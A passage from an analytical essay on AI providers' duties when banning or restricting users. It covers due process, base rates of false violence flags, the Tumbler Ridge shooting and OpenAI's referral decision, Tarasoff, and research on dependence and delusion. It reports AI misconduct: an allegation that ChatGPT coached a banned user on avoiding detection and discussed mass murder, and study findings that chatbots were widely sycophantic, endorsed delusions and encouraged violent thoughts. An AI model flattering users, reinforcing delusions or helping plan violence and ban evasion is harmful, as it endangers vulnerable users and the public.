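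Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that the idea can do what its supporters want. Lina Khan and David Pozen are legal scholars, and their main example is Facebook. They set out several objections in a shorter post introducing a symposium on the article:

- Directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders.
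- Doctors and lawyers give individualized judgments, while Facebook supplies access to a communications network.
- A patient understands and approves the core terms of the relationship, but surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users do not know that it collects data to classify their interests.
- The real problem is Facebook's market dominance and business model, and talk of loyalty may distract lawmakers from regulating either.

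The objection about individualized judgment is weaker when applied to a chatbot, because someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together has to reveal what they take and gets an answer about those medicines. The conflict with shareholders is harder to dismiss. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) defends Balkin's model against critics who consider it incompatible with Delaware corporate law, which governs many large American companies. Directors must already obey laws that cost shareholders money, and a legal duty to users could be another. But a law does not remove the incentive to do as little as possible. A free user who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day costs money to serve, and a provider may lose nothing by mistakenly banning that person.

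Khan and Pozen's worry about market power also applies to bans. If one company controlled access to a service everyone needed, a promise of loyalty would be a poor substitute for competition or regulation.

### Utilities, carriers and professional bodies

Lawmakers have long put special duties on businesses that people cannot easily do without. Jackson lost her constitutional claim, but American utility regulators commonly require notice before a shut-off, and many require a delay if a doctor certifies that someone in the home is seriously ill. The case for these rules is that the service is essential and the customer has no alternative. AI providers currently meet the second condition poorly because they have competitors.

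Under the older law of common carriers, a business could owe duties to the public without being a monopoly. Innkeepers and ferrymen offered their services to the public, so courts required them to serve anyone who would pay a reasonable price, unless they had a good reason to refuse. A provider that lets almost any adult sign up makes a similar offer. In a 2021 opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that lawmakers might treat some digital platforms as common carriers. Unlike a ferry, an AI model writes the answer itself, and its maker may bear some responsibility for the content. A carrier's duties would mainly stop a provider from removing people for no reason. It could still remove them for misconduct, as a railroad can put a violent passenger off the train.

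Courts have also required fair procedure from private bodies that control people's working lives. English judges apply the rules of natural justice to some expulsions from unions and professional associations. Those rules chiefly require that the accused have a hearing and that nobody judge their own case. In Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. (2000), the California Supreme Court extended a similar doctrine to an insurer that had dropped an obstetrician from its lists of preferred doctors. Although the contract allowed either side to end the arrangement without cause, the court held that the insurer owed him fair procedure if it was so powerful that removal would significantly impair an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practice in the area.

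Potvin is the closest of these precedents to a ban by a company, and it shows that a no-cause clause does not always excuse a company from fair procedure. But it protects people against businesses with great power over their livelihoods. A freelance programmer who can switch to another model within days would struggle to show that a provider has such power. A banned user's case would be stronger if several large providers shared a list of banned people, because a mistake by one could then shut someone out of most of the market.

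### Decisions by software

Danielle Citron's argument rests on how organizations make decisions. Her 2008 paper *Technological Due Process* describes government computer systems that cut off people's Medicaid and food stamps with little human involvement. Some kept no record of the facts and rules behind a decision, so the person losing benefits could not tell what to dispute. Officials who heard challenges tended to presume the computer was right. Programmers also changed rules by accident when they translated them into code, so the system could make the same mistake in case after case.

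Citron concludes that individual hearings are no longer enough, and that someone must also investigate the system itself. The usual constitutional balancing test, from Mathews v. Eldridge, is poorly suited to deciding whether to investigate, because finding out why a program went wrong costs too much to justify in any single case, even if the correction would help thousands of people.

The law imposes these duties on agencies, not companies, but the reasons for them apply to both. If a provider's classifier mistakes crime fiction for planning a murder, it may flag hundreds of novelists, and a reviewer who sees the label first may be more inclined to read each draft as a murder plan. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue that the due process tradition should inform safeguards for automated scoring. They want regulators to be able to test the systems and individuals to have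 a meaningful chance to challenge adverse decisions.

A provider could answer that users accepted automated enforcement when they signed up. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), a chapter on contracts that push people into automated adjudication, argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to sign away basic rights, even if a utilitarian calculation suggests they would gain. For most users, access to a chatbot probably doesn't involve a basic right. But their consent to automated enforcement is still doubtful, because they cannot negotiate that term if they want the product.

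### Where the comparison with a doctor breaks down

A doctor who dismisses a patient knows the diagnosis and roughly what will happen without treatment, but an AI provider has usually not examined the user and may have only some text, which could be a confession, a joke or a scene from a play. It would be unreasonable to expect the provider to assess the user's medical needs or find them a therapist. However, when its reviewers read an account's history before a ban, the provider learns more about that user than it knows about almost anyone else. If the history contains months of messages about being alone, the provider cannot claim to know nothing about how the ban might affect the user.

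The provider may also not know who the user is. This limits how it can help, since it cannot call the relatives of someone known only by an email address. But many duties do not require knowing someone's name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who sees someone slip poison into a stranger's drink at a bar. The witness has a duty to warn the stranger without knowing who they are. Similarly, a provider can send a notice to an anonymous account and ask whether losing access would cause serious harm.

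Scale is a better objection. Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Ten minutes of human attention for each would take 1.9 million hours, or about 1,800 people working full time for six months. No medical practice faces a comparable number of cases. But a provider does not have to treat every account alike. If it used easily checked signals, such as the account's age and payment history, to pick out the one case in a hundred where an error would hurt most, reviewing those cases for ten minutes each would take about 18 people. The signals would miss some users, so the others would still need a simple way to ask for review. Scale also makes errors worse, because one bad rule can remove thousands of people within hours.

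Bad actors can exploit any process that delays a ban. A fraudster who gets 30 days' notice has 30 more days to commit fraud, copy data or open new accounts. The provider can prevent this by suspending the account at once and hearing the user afterward. American dialysis rules work somewhat like this, with a shorter procedure for patients who pose an immediate and severe threat. Innocent users who are suspended this way lose access while they wait for a review, so the review has to come quickly.

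### Whether another model can take its place

An AI company might say that a banned user can go elsewhere. As far as the models' capability goes, this is often true. The user can open an account with one of several other companies that offer capable models. Some companies, such as the Chinese company Moonshot with its Kimi series, also publish models that anyone can download, and no company can remotely switch off a downloaded copy. Few people own hardware that can run the largest of these models, but users can rent access from someone who does.

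But a model that performs the same tasks just as well starts without the old model's memory of the user, including details such as the name of the user's late wife. Even a user who pastes in a year of saved conversations may find that the replies feel different. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out that it is hard to take a companion to another platform because the industry has no standards for moving data between services. Much of their analysis is speculative, as they acknowledge, but they give a real example. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from its main interface, some users mourned the older model, even though they still had their accounts and a newer model from the same company. Their complaints can't establish how common such grief is, but they do show that a more capable replacement did not satisfy everyone.

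Whether a user can replace a provider also depends on whether another will accept them, as it did for Brenda Payton. Conduct that breaks one provider's rules may also break another's.

Providers partly control how much a banned user loses. A company that lets banned users export their conversations and saved settings in a usable form makes its product easier to replace, and so owes them less otherwise. If it instead deletes everything on the day of the ban, it makes the loss worse and should have to justify the deletion separately from the ban.

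### What determines the strength of the duty

Together, these arguments make a provider's duty depend on four things. Inducement is how far the company encouraged this kind of reliance, and it explains why the duty falls on this company rather than someone else. Severity is how badly the loss would hurt the user. Replaceability is how quickly the user could get what matters to them elsewhere. Knowledge is what the provider knows about the user's situation or could reasonably find out. The "should have known" standard the court applied to the psychiatrist in *Marshall v. Klebanov* seems fair for a company that has already read the conversations. Goodin's other two conditions, inequality and discretion, also matter, but they hardly vary between users because the company has more power than nearly all of them.

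How much each factor matters depends on the others. If the loss is trivial, even heavy advertising will create little duty. If the loss is grave but the user can find a good substitute the same day, the provider may owe little more than a day to switch. Four invented users show how the factors combine.

| User | Inducement | Severity of loss | Replaceability | Provider's knowledge | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
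| Spammer with 400 accounts | None for spam | Low | High | Clear pattern of abuse | Weak |
| Five-person software firm | High | High, mainly financial | Good within weeks | High | Substantial |
| Isolated companion user | High | Possibly very high | Low | High after a review | Strongest |
| Blind user of image description | Fairly high | High and immediate | Good within days | Low unless she tells the provider | Strong but short |

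The spammer uses 400 accounts to write fake product reviews. The provider may close them all immediately, and it owes him no help finding another tool. It should still give him a way to contest the decision, because it may have the wrong person. A small marketing agency that manages many clients from one office could look like a spammer to software.

The software firm sells dentists a scheduling tool that it built on the provider's model, as the provider's marketing encouraged. One of the firm's customers uses the tool to send threats. The firm could switch to another model, but rewriting and testing its product would take perhaps three weeks, and a sudden ban could bankrupt it before then. The provider has the firm's contact details from the contract and the bills. It should remove the offending customer if it can. If it can't, it should give the firm time to switch models, unless the danger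 is too urgent to wait.

The companion user is a widower who has talked to the same character every evening for 14 months on an app that the provider sells as a companion. He has told it that he speaks to no one else. Then he repeatedly asks for sexual content that the provider forbids. The provider invited his attachment, and a rival could not easily replace the shared history. The provider's duty to him is therefore the strongest of the four, though it need not give him a permanent right to the service. John Weaver was eventually allowed to stop treating Payton, after years of trying to make the arrangement work. Here the provider could begin by blocking only the forbidden content.

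A blind user lives alone and uses a chatbot on her phone to read her the labels on her medicine bottles. The provider advertises this feature but does not know that she depends on it. Then an automated check wrongly links her account to a stolen credit card. Other services can describe images, and she might be comfortable with one by the end of the week, but she has to take the right pills tonight. A notice that her screen reader can read, with a button to report an urgent need, would let her tell the provider that she depends on the feature. The provider could then keep image description running for a few days while it checks the card.

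## Misuse and danger to others as grounds for a ban

A user can lose the right to the service by endangering other people, even if the provider owes that user a strong duty. But providers use "misuse" for anything from a false billing address to a planned massacre. The evidence and the certainty a provider needs before it acts both differ from one kind of misuse to another.

### The evidence each kind of misuse leaves

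Fraud and spam show up mostly in account records. A provider can see that 400 accounts share one payment card, that they were all created within an hour, or that a bank has reversed their charges. Each sign may be innocent, since families share cards and offices share internet addresses, but together they can make a strong case. The user can answer the evidence with a document, such as an invoice or a letter from the bank, and the provider rarely has to guess the user's intent.

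Someone who signs up from an unsupported country leaves similar traces, including an internet address, a phone number and the country where their payment card was issued. These suggest where a connection comes from, which may not be where the person lives. Automated checks can misclassify a Canadian on a week's business trip as a resident of the country she is visiting. She has probably harmed nobody, so the provider can usually safely ask her where she lives before it acts.

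When a user makes a harmful request, such as for working malware, the provider usually has the whole exchange but may not know the user's purpose. A security tester, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, may need the same code as a thief. Earlier messages may make the purpose clear by mentioning a client or a victim. For some material the purpose hardly matters. Sexual images of children, for example, are illegal whatever the user intends, and American law requires online companies to report them to a national clearinghouse once they know of them.

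Planned violence is the hardest to judge because it has not happened yet. A provider may have every word a user typed and still not know whether he owns a gun, means what he writes, or is working on a novel. A request for fiction does not prove that the user is harmless. According to The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026), a man whose wife died in a school shooting alleges that the shooter repeatedly had ChatGPT write stories in which she herself shot people. Many harmless people presumably ask for violent stories too, and a reviewer would have to read closely to notice that the killer in the story is the user.

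All this evidence is tied to an account, which someone other than its owner may have been using. The owner can therefore be banned for something a thief or a younger brother typed.

### How sure a provider must be

Providers' contracts require little proof for a ban, sometimes only the company's own belief that the user broke the rules. Civil courts generally require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, and criminal courts convict only when no reasonable doubt remains. For ordinary misuse, the civil standard seems about right for a ban, because a provider should not remove a customer who it thinks probably did not break the rules.

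If a user may be about to hurt someone, waiting until guilt is probable could be reckless. A provider can use decision theory to set the threshold for a ban. Let *p* be the probability that the user is dangerous, *C* the harm a ban does to an innocent user, and *B* the harm it prevents if the user is dangerous. On average, banning does more good than harm when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* is 99 times *C*, this is true whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%.

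*B* is the harm a ban would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the user threatens. Banning someone who plans a school shooting prevents little harm if they would carry on with another account. If *B* is only four times *C*, the bar rises from 1% to 20%. So a severe threat justifies a ban on weak evidence only if the ban is likely to help. The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure *B* or *C* precisely. People who think it wrong in itself to treat an innocent person as a would-be killer will want a higher bar than the formula gives.

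A provider must also distinguish what a user wrote from what the user will do. It can often prove from the text alone that the user broke a rule against violent content, and that may be enough for a ban. But calling the police requires a judgment that the user is dangerous, which the same text may not support.

### Why most flags for planned violence are false

Because few people plan violence, even a very good detector will mostly flag people who are not planning any. A hypothetical provider has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. Its software flags 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That makes 900 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones, so under 1% of the flags are correct.

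The software is still useful, because a flag raises the chance that a given user is planning violence from one in 100,000 to about one in 112. But so few users plan violence that a flagged user is almost certainly innocent.

The same software would do much better against spam if a million of the 100 million users were spammers.

| | Planned violence | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Users doing it | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
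| Correct flags | 900 | 900,000 |
| False flags | About 100,000 | 99,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 90% |

The provider could reasonably let this software ban spammers automatically, as long as the 99,000 people it wrongly removed could get the mistake fixed quickly. Using it to ban people automatically for planning violence would remove 111 innocent users for every planner it caught. For even half of those flags to be correct while the software still caught 900 planners, engineers would have to cut the rate of false flags from one in 1,000 innocent users to about nine in a million.

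People therefore need to read the flagged conversations, and a large company can afford that. If the 100,900 flags came in over a year and each took ten minutes to review, eight full-time reviewers could handle them. There are too many bans to review every spam case this way, but flags for violence are far fewer, so volume is no excuse for not reviewing them.

Reviewers will make mistakes too. Suppose they recognize 80% of the planners the software flagged and correctly clear 98% of the innocent users. They would still judge 2,000 innocent people and 720 planners dangerous, so nearly three-quarters of the people they judged dangerous would be innocent. They would also clear 180 planners, on top of the 100 the software missed. A second reviewer helps most by bringing something the first lacks, such as training in threat assessment or knowledge of the user's other accounts, because two people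 who read the same ambiguous paragraph may well misread it in the same way.

The example also simplifies by treating every user as either planning violence or not. People move between fantasy and intention, and many who write about killing never attempt it, so some of the 720 "planners" would never have hurt anyone.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then attacked the secondary school, where she killed five children and an educational assistant and wounded 27 people before killing herself (ABC News, *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing*, 2026).

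OpenAI had banned her eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, gave its account in a letter of February 26 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged her ChatGPT account and sent it to human reviewers to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account for violating the policy but did not refer her to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

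It is unclear how close OpenAI came to calling the police. The company told reporters that it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities, according to a summary of the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the attack. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact the police, but company leaders decided against it. Edelson PC is a law firm that represents victims and their families against OpenAI, so it has an interest in how people see the case.

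The plaintiffs go further, alleging that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). They say Chris Lehane's public relations and policy team overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and denied that political or public relations considerations play any part in such decisions. But the two sides agree on the facts that matter most for judging the ban: OpenAI's staff read the conversations and the company banned the account, but nobody told the police.

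Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, but it found this account only after the police had released her name, as paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports. In an amended complaint filed on December 8, 2026, the plaintiffs allege that she told ChatGPT that OpenAI had deactivated her earlier account for violent content. They say the chatbot then advised her on avoiding detection, and that she discussed mass murder with it for several more months. If so, OpenAI's systems missed a clear sign of ban evasion.

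In the February letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a user who may pose an imminent risk even if the user never states the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behavior now help with difficult cases. O'Leary acknowledged that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account under the new rules. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds its software uses to flag violence.

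O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", which probably means before the attack. She did not mention rechecking cases that staff had closed under the old criteria. A company that decides its threshold was too high has good reason to reopen at least the borderline cases, since the people in them may still be dangerous.

OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, apologized in April for the failure to alert the police. That month the families of seven people killed or injured in the attack sued the company and Altman, accusing OpenAI of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Another 30 people who had been at the school filed suits in a federal court in San Francisco on September 2. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits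 on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, filing dozens of motions (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*) and arguing that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province sued in California on September 21. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province too accuses OpenAI's leaders of rejecting a recommendation to notify the police. OpenAI then lost an attempt to keep the chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*), and the plaintiffs quoted from them in the December complaint. The logs may show what ChatGPT wrote, but they cannot show who at OpenAI decided against calling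 the police, or why.

Officials are also investigating people and companies connected to such attacks. American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy in the Tumbler Ridge attack, saying that she advised Van Rootselaar and agreed not to call the police. Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice.

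### What the ban did and did not do

The June ban closed Van Rootselaar's account but did nothing about the danger she posed. It also didn't keep her off ChatGPT, because she had a second account.

It also made her harder for OpenAI to recognize. Her first account contained the flagged conversations and, according to the December complaint, her statement that she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI did not connect her second account to the first. If she had moved to another company's chatbot, OpenAI would no longer have seen what she wrote, and if she had run a downloaded model on her own computer, no provider could have seen it.

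Leaving a dangerous person's account open in order to watch them is defensible only if the model reliably refuses to assist them and someone actually monitors the account, perhaps for a few days while the police decide what to do. If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar practical help and encouragement after the ban. A ban that kept her out would have denied her that help, at least from OpenAI.

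Providers can make bans harder to evade by checking whether a new account shares a phone number, payment card or device with a banned one. These checks also catch innocent people, such as a banned user's sister who uses the same laptop or strangers who use the same library computer. Requiring identity documents from every user would stop more evasion. But it would force millions of people who have done nothing wrong to give up their anonymity, and a banned user could still borrow a friend's account. OpenAI's promise to prioritize "the highest risk offenders" is a sensible compromise, because the intrusion is easier to justify for a few people whose conversations reviewers have read and found alarming.

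A provider that bans someone over possible violence should decide at the same time whether to tell anyone else, because a ban alone may protect only the provider's own service. It should also record its reasons, preserve the evidence and look for linked accounts.

### The therapist's duty to protect

Therapists faced a similar problem long before AI companies did. In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff, who was abroad for the summer. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, judged him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered the clinic to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her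 parents. Poddar stopped going to therapy, and in October he killed her.

In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), a suit brought by the victim's parents, the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. This may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The court expected therapists to use the skill ordinary in their profession, not to predict violence perfectly. It recognized the value of confidentiality but gave more weight to the victim's safety.

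California has since narrowed the duty. In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), the same court considered a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighborhood if released. The county let him go home, and he killed a boy within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. Legislators later limited therapists' liability mainly to cases where a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Under either rule, there might be no duty to warn about a user who writes about attacking an unnamed school, even though such an attack could kill far more people.

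OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn anyone in the Florida State University case and says it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A provider usually knows much less than a therapist, who meets the patient and can ask follow-up questions. But ignorance is a weaker defense where trained staff have read the conversations and considered calling the police. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's knowledge in June 2025 was closer to what a therapist might have, although its staff had never met the user.

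Tarasoff also gives a reason to doubt that a call to the police would have been enough. In its suit, British Columbia asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). A call could have prevented it, but Poddar's psychologist did call the police, and they released him. The strongest argument for a referral is that the police can do things a provider cannot, such as visit the person, talk to the family and find out whether there are guns in the home.

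### The case against frequent police referral

If the invented provider referred all 2,720 people its reviewers judged dangerous, police might visit 2,000 innocent people. Some would be teenagers who wrote something gruesome. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. Encounters between armed officers and people in a mental health crisis sometimes end in death. Even a visit that goes well may leave an innocent person with a police record.

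Referral also reduces users' privacy. People ask chatbots about things they would mention to few other people, and a provider that reports a threat may have to hand over much of the surrounding conversation. A company with users worldwide must also consider which police force will receive the report. In some countries, officers might treat a dissident's angry message about the president as a murder plot.

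Some users will stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect the provider to report them. Justice William Clark made this argument about therapy in his Tarasoff dissent, warning that patients would avoid treatment or hold back what they most needed to discuss, so that violence might increase. The economist Griffin Edwards later compared American states before and after they adopted duty-to-warn laws, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%. The effect is surprisingly large, and other differences between the states may explain some of it. The estimate also concerns therapy, which can make a patient less dangerous. Keeping a user's trust does no good if the chatbot encourages his plans, but it may do some good if he is willing to say he is angry and the chatbot persuades him to call a friend or a crisis line.

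These objections count against reporting every alarming conversation, but they are weaker when several trained people have read the conversations and believe the threat is real. Even then, the word "imminent" in OpenAI's policy can prevent a report. The attack in Tumbler Ridge came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer in June 2025 could have found the threat credible and still concluded, correctly, that it was not imminent. The duty in Tarasoff applies when there is a serious danger of violence, even if the violence is not imminent. If a threat is credible but has no date, a provider could refer it to a specialist police unit for assessment without asking for officers to visit the user that night.

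Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that incidents like Tumbler Ridge show the risk of letting companies regulate themselves rather than requiring them to report violent threats. A company has reasons to stay quiet. The plaintiffs allege that reporting would have required OpenAI to give the police logs in which its own product coached a teenager in mass murder. But a law that punished companies only for failing to report would push them to report almost everything, and the police would face the same flood of false alarms. A better rule might let outside experts regularly examine a sample of cases, including those in which a provider banned someone for violent content and chose not to call the police.

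## Unsafe reliance as a ground for restriction

A user can be in danger without breaking any rule or threatening anyone. A provider that wants to restrict such a user for their own good needs reason to think that using the system is harming them and that using it less would help. If the user is a competent adult who wants to continue, the provider also has to explain why the user should not make that choice.

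### Four forms and the signs they leave

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes emotional dependence as intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company looks for exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. By either definition, a widower who looks forward to his evening chat with a companion character isn't dependent, though he may be if he has stopped answering his daughter's calls. A provider can find affection in his messages, but it will learn about the unanswered calls only if he mentions them.

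A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence, and a chatbot can reinforce one by agreeing with it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines chat logs from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The researchers used a language model to label 391,562 messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning that they flattered or agreed too readily, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. About a third of the time, chatbots responded to a user's violent thoughts by encouraging them. Because the researchers chose logs that showed delusions, these percentages don't show how common these patterns are among ordinary users. The labels were also designed to describe known cases rather than detect new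 ones.

Some people use a chatbot in place of medical care. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for help with their mental health, including almost half of those in severe distress. But some of them may also see a therapist, and others may not have access to one. A provider can't infer from a question about antidepressants that the user is relying on the chatbot instead of a doctor. It needs a clearer sign, such as a message saying the user has stopped taking the pills, or it can have the chatbot ask.

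Compulsive use is use that a person struggles to control and that harms them. Long hours alone don't show compulsion, though providers can measure them easily. A translator, for example, may work with a chatbot all day without any compulsion. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, compared several measures of time and found significant differences between groups only in how often people used chatbots and how their use had changed, not in the length of a single session. Repeatedly deleting and reinstalling the app, or writing about having tried to stop, would be better evidence.

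OpenAI has built software to look for some of these signs. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes 25 classifiers. Five of them check a whole conversation for broad themes such as loneliness, dependence or problematic use. If one of these finds a match, narrower classifiers look for particular behavior, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user "honey". In the basic version, a single matching message marked the whole conversation, so long conversations were more likely to produce false positives. The researchers treated the results as descriptive statistics, not precise judgments about individual conversations, but a provider that restricts someone needs a judgment about that individual.

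### How common the signs are

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates. Anthropic's come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

| Sign | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | OpenAI |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% of weekly users | OpenAI |
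| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% of conversations | Sharma and colleagues |

These percentages are small, but ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time. From that figure, Platformer calculated that 1.2 million people might be too attached to the chatbot in a given week and that 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania.

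OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers a lot, and that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases. Anthropic's figures count conversations, so one troubled person can appear many times. Its researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell brief distress from a lasting problem. They found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. They think this is probably an underestimate, since people may never return to the chat to report what happened.

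As with planned violence, most flags on individual users would be wrong. If 0.15% of users were unhealthily attached, and a classifier caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else, about one flag in eight would be correct. A flag that unreliable would justify having the chatbot ask how the user is doing, but not taking away the user's access.

### Whether use causes the harm

Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more, so a correlation between heavy use and loneliness is weak evidence that chatbots make people lonely. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial in which researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging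 voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, socialized less, and reported more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But the participants chose how long to chat, so the trial does not establish that the extra time caused the harm. It also had no group without a chatbot. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, far less than someone who talks to a companion all night.

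The random assignments are better evidence about cause. At typical levels of use, people assigned personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. People who used either voice were less dependent than those who typed. A provider that assumed personal topics or a warm voice must create dependence could restrict the wrong thing.

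*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the chatbot's manner more directly. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", for example by having it claim feelings or share more about itself over time. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions raised separation distress, measured as sadness when conversations ended, by about six points on a 100-point scale compared with the cooler versions. These versions were also more engaging, but that advantage shrank from 11 points to four over 20 sessions. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

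This is good evidence that a provider's design choices can cause attachment, but weaker evidence of serious harm, because being a little sadder when a chat ends is much milder than being unable to cope without it.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software to block more than 30 assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Their emotional state did not measurably improve. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks later, the two-week group was still less lonely.

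The study does not show that cutting off dependent users would make them less lonely. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and all had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many people who would find stopping hardest. They also knew when their access would return. People who used AI for more hours a day did not benefit more, although those with older accounts did.

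Companion apps can also help people. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which companions temporarily relieved loneliness, in one case about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a companion helped less than texting with a human peer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people, but it is observational. A limit might push a user toward a friend if they have one to call, but otherwise it might just leave them without company.

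The causes of delusions are harder to study, because it would be unethical to assign people to use a chatbot in order to make them delusional. Psychiatric patients described machines that controlled their minds as early as 1919, and some of the people in Moore's study might have become delusional without a chatbot. But chatbots repeatedly endorsed delusions in the logs, which is reason enough for a provider to stop its product from doing so.

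### Paternalism and adult choice

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do anything. But he thought it acceptable to grab a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man did not want to fall into the river.

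The philosopher Joel Feinberg later developed this into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes only to stop a choice that is not voluntary, for example because the person is deluded or misinformed, or to delay a choice long enough to find out whether it is voluntary. A hard paternalist overrides even an informed and voluntary choice.

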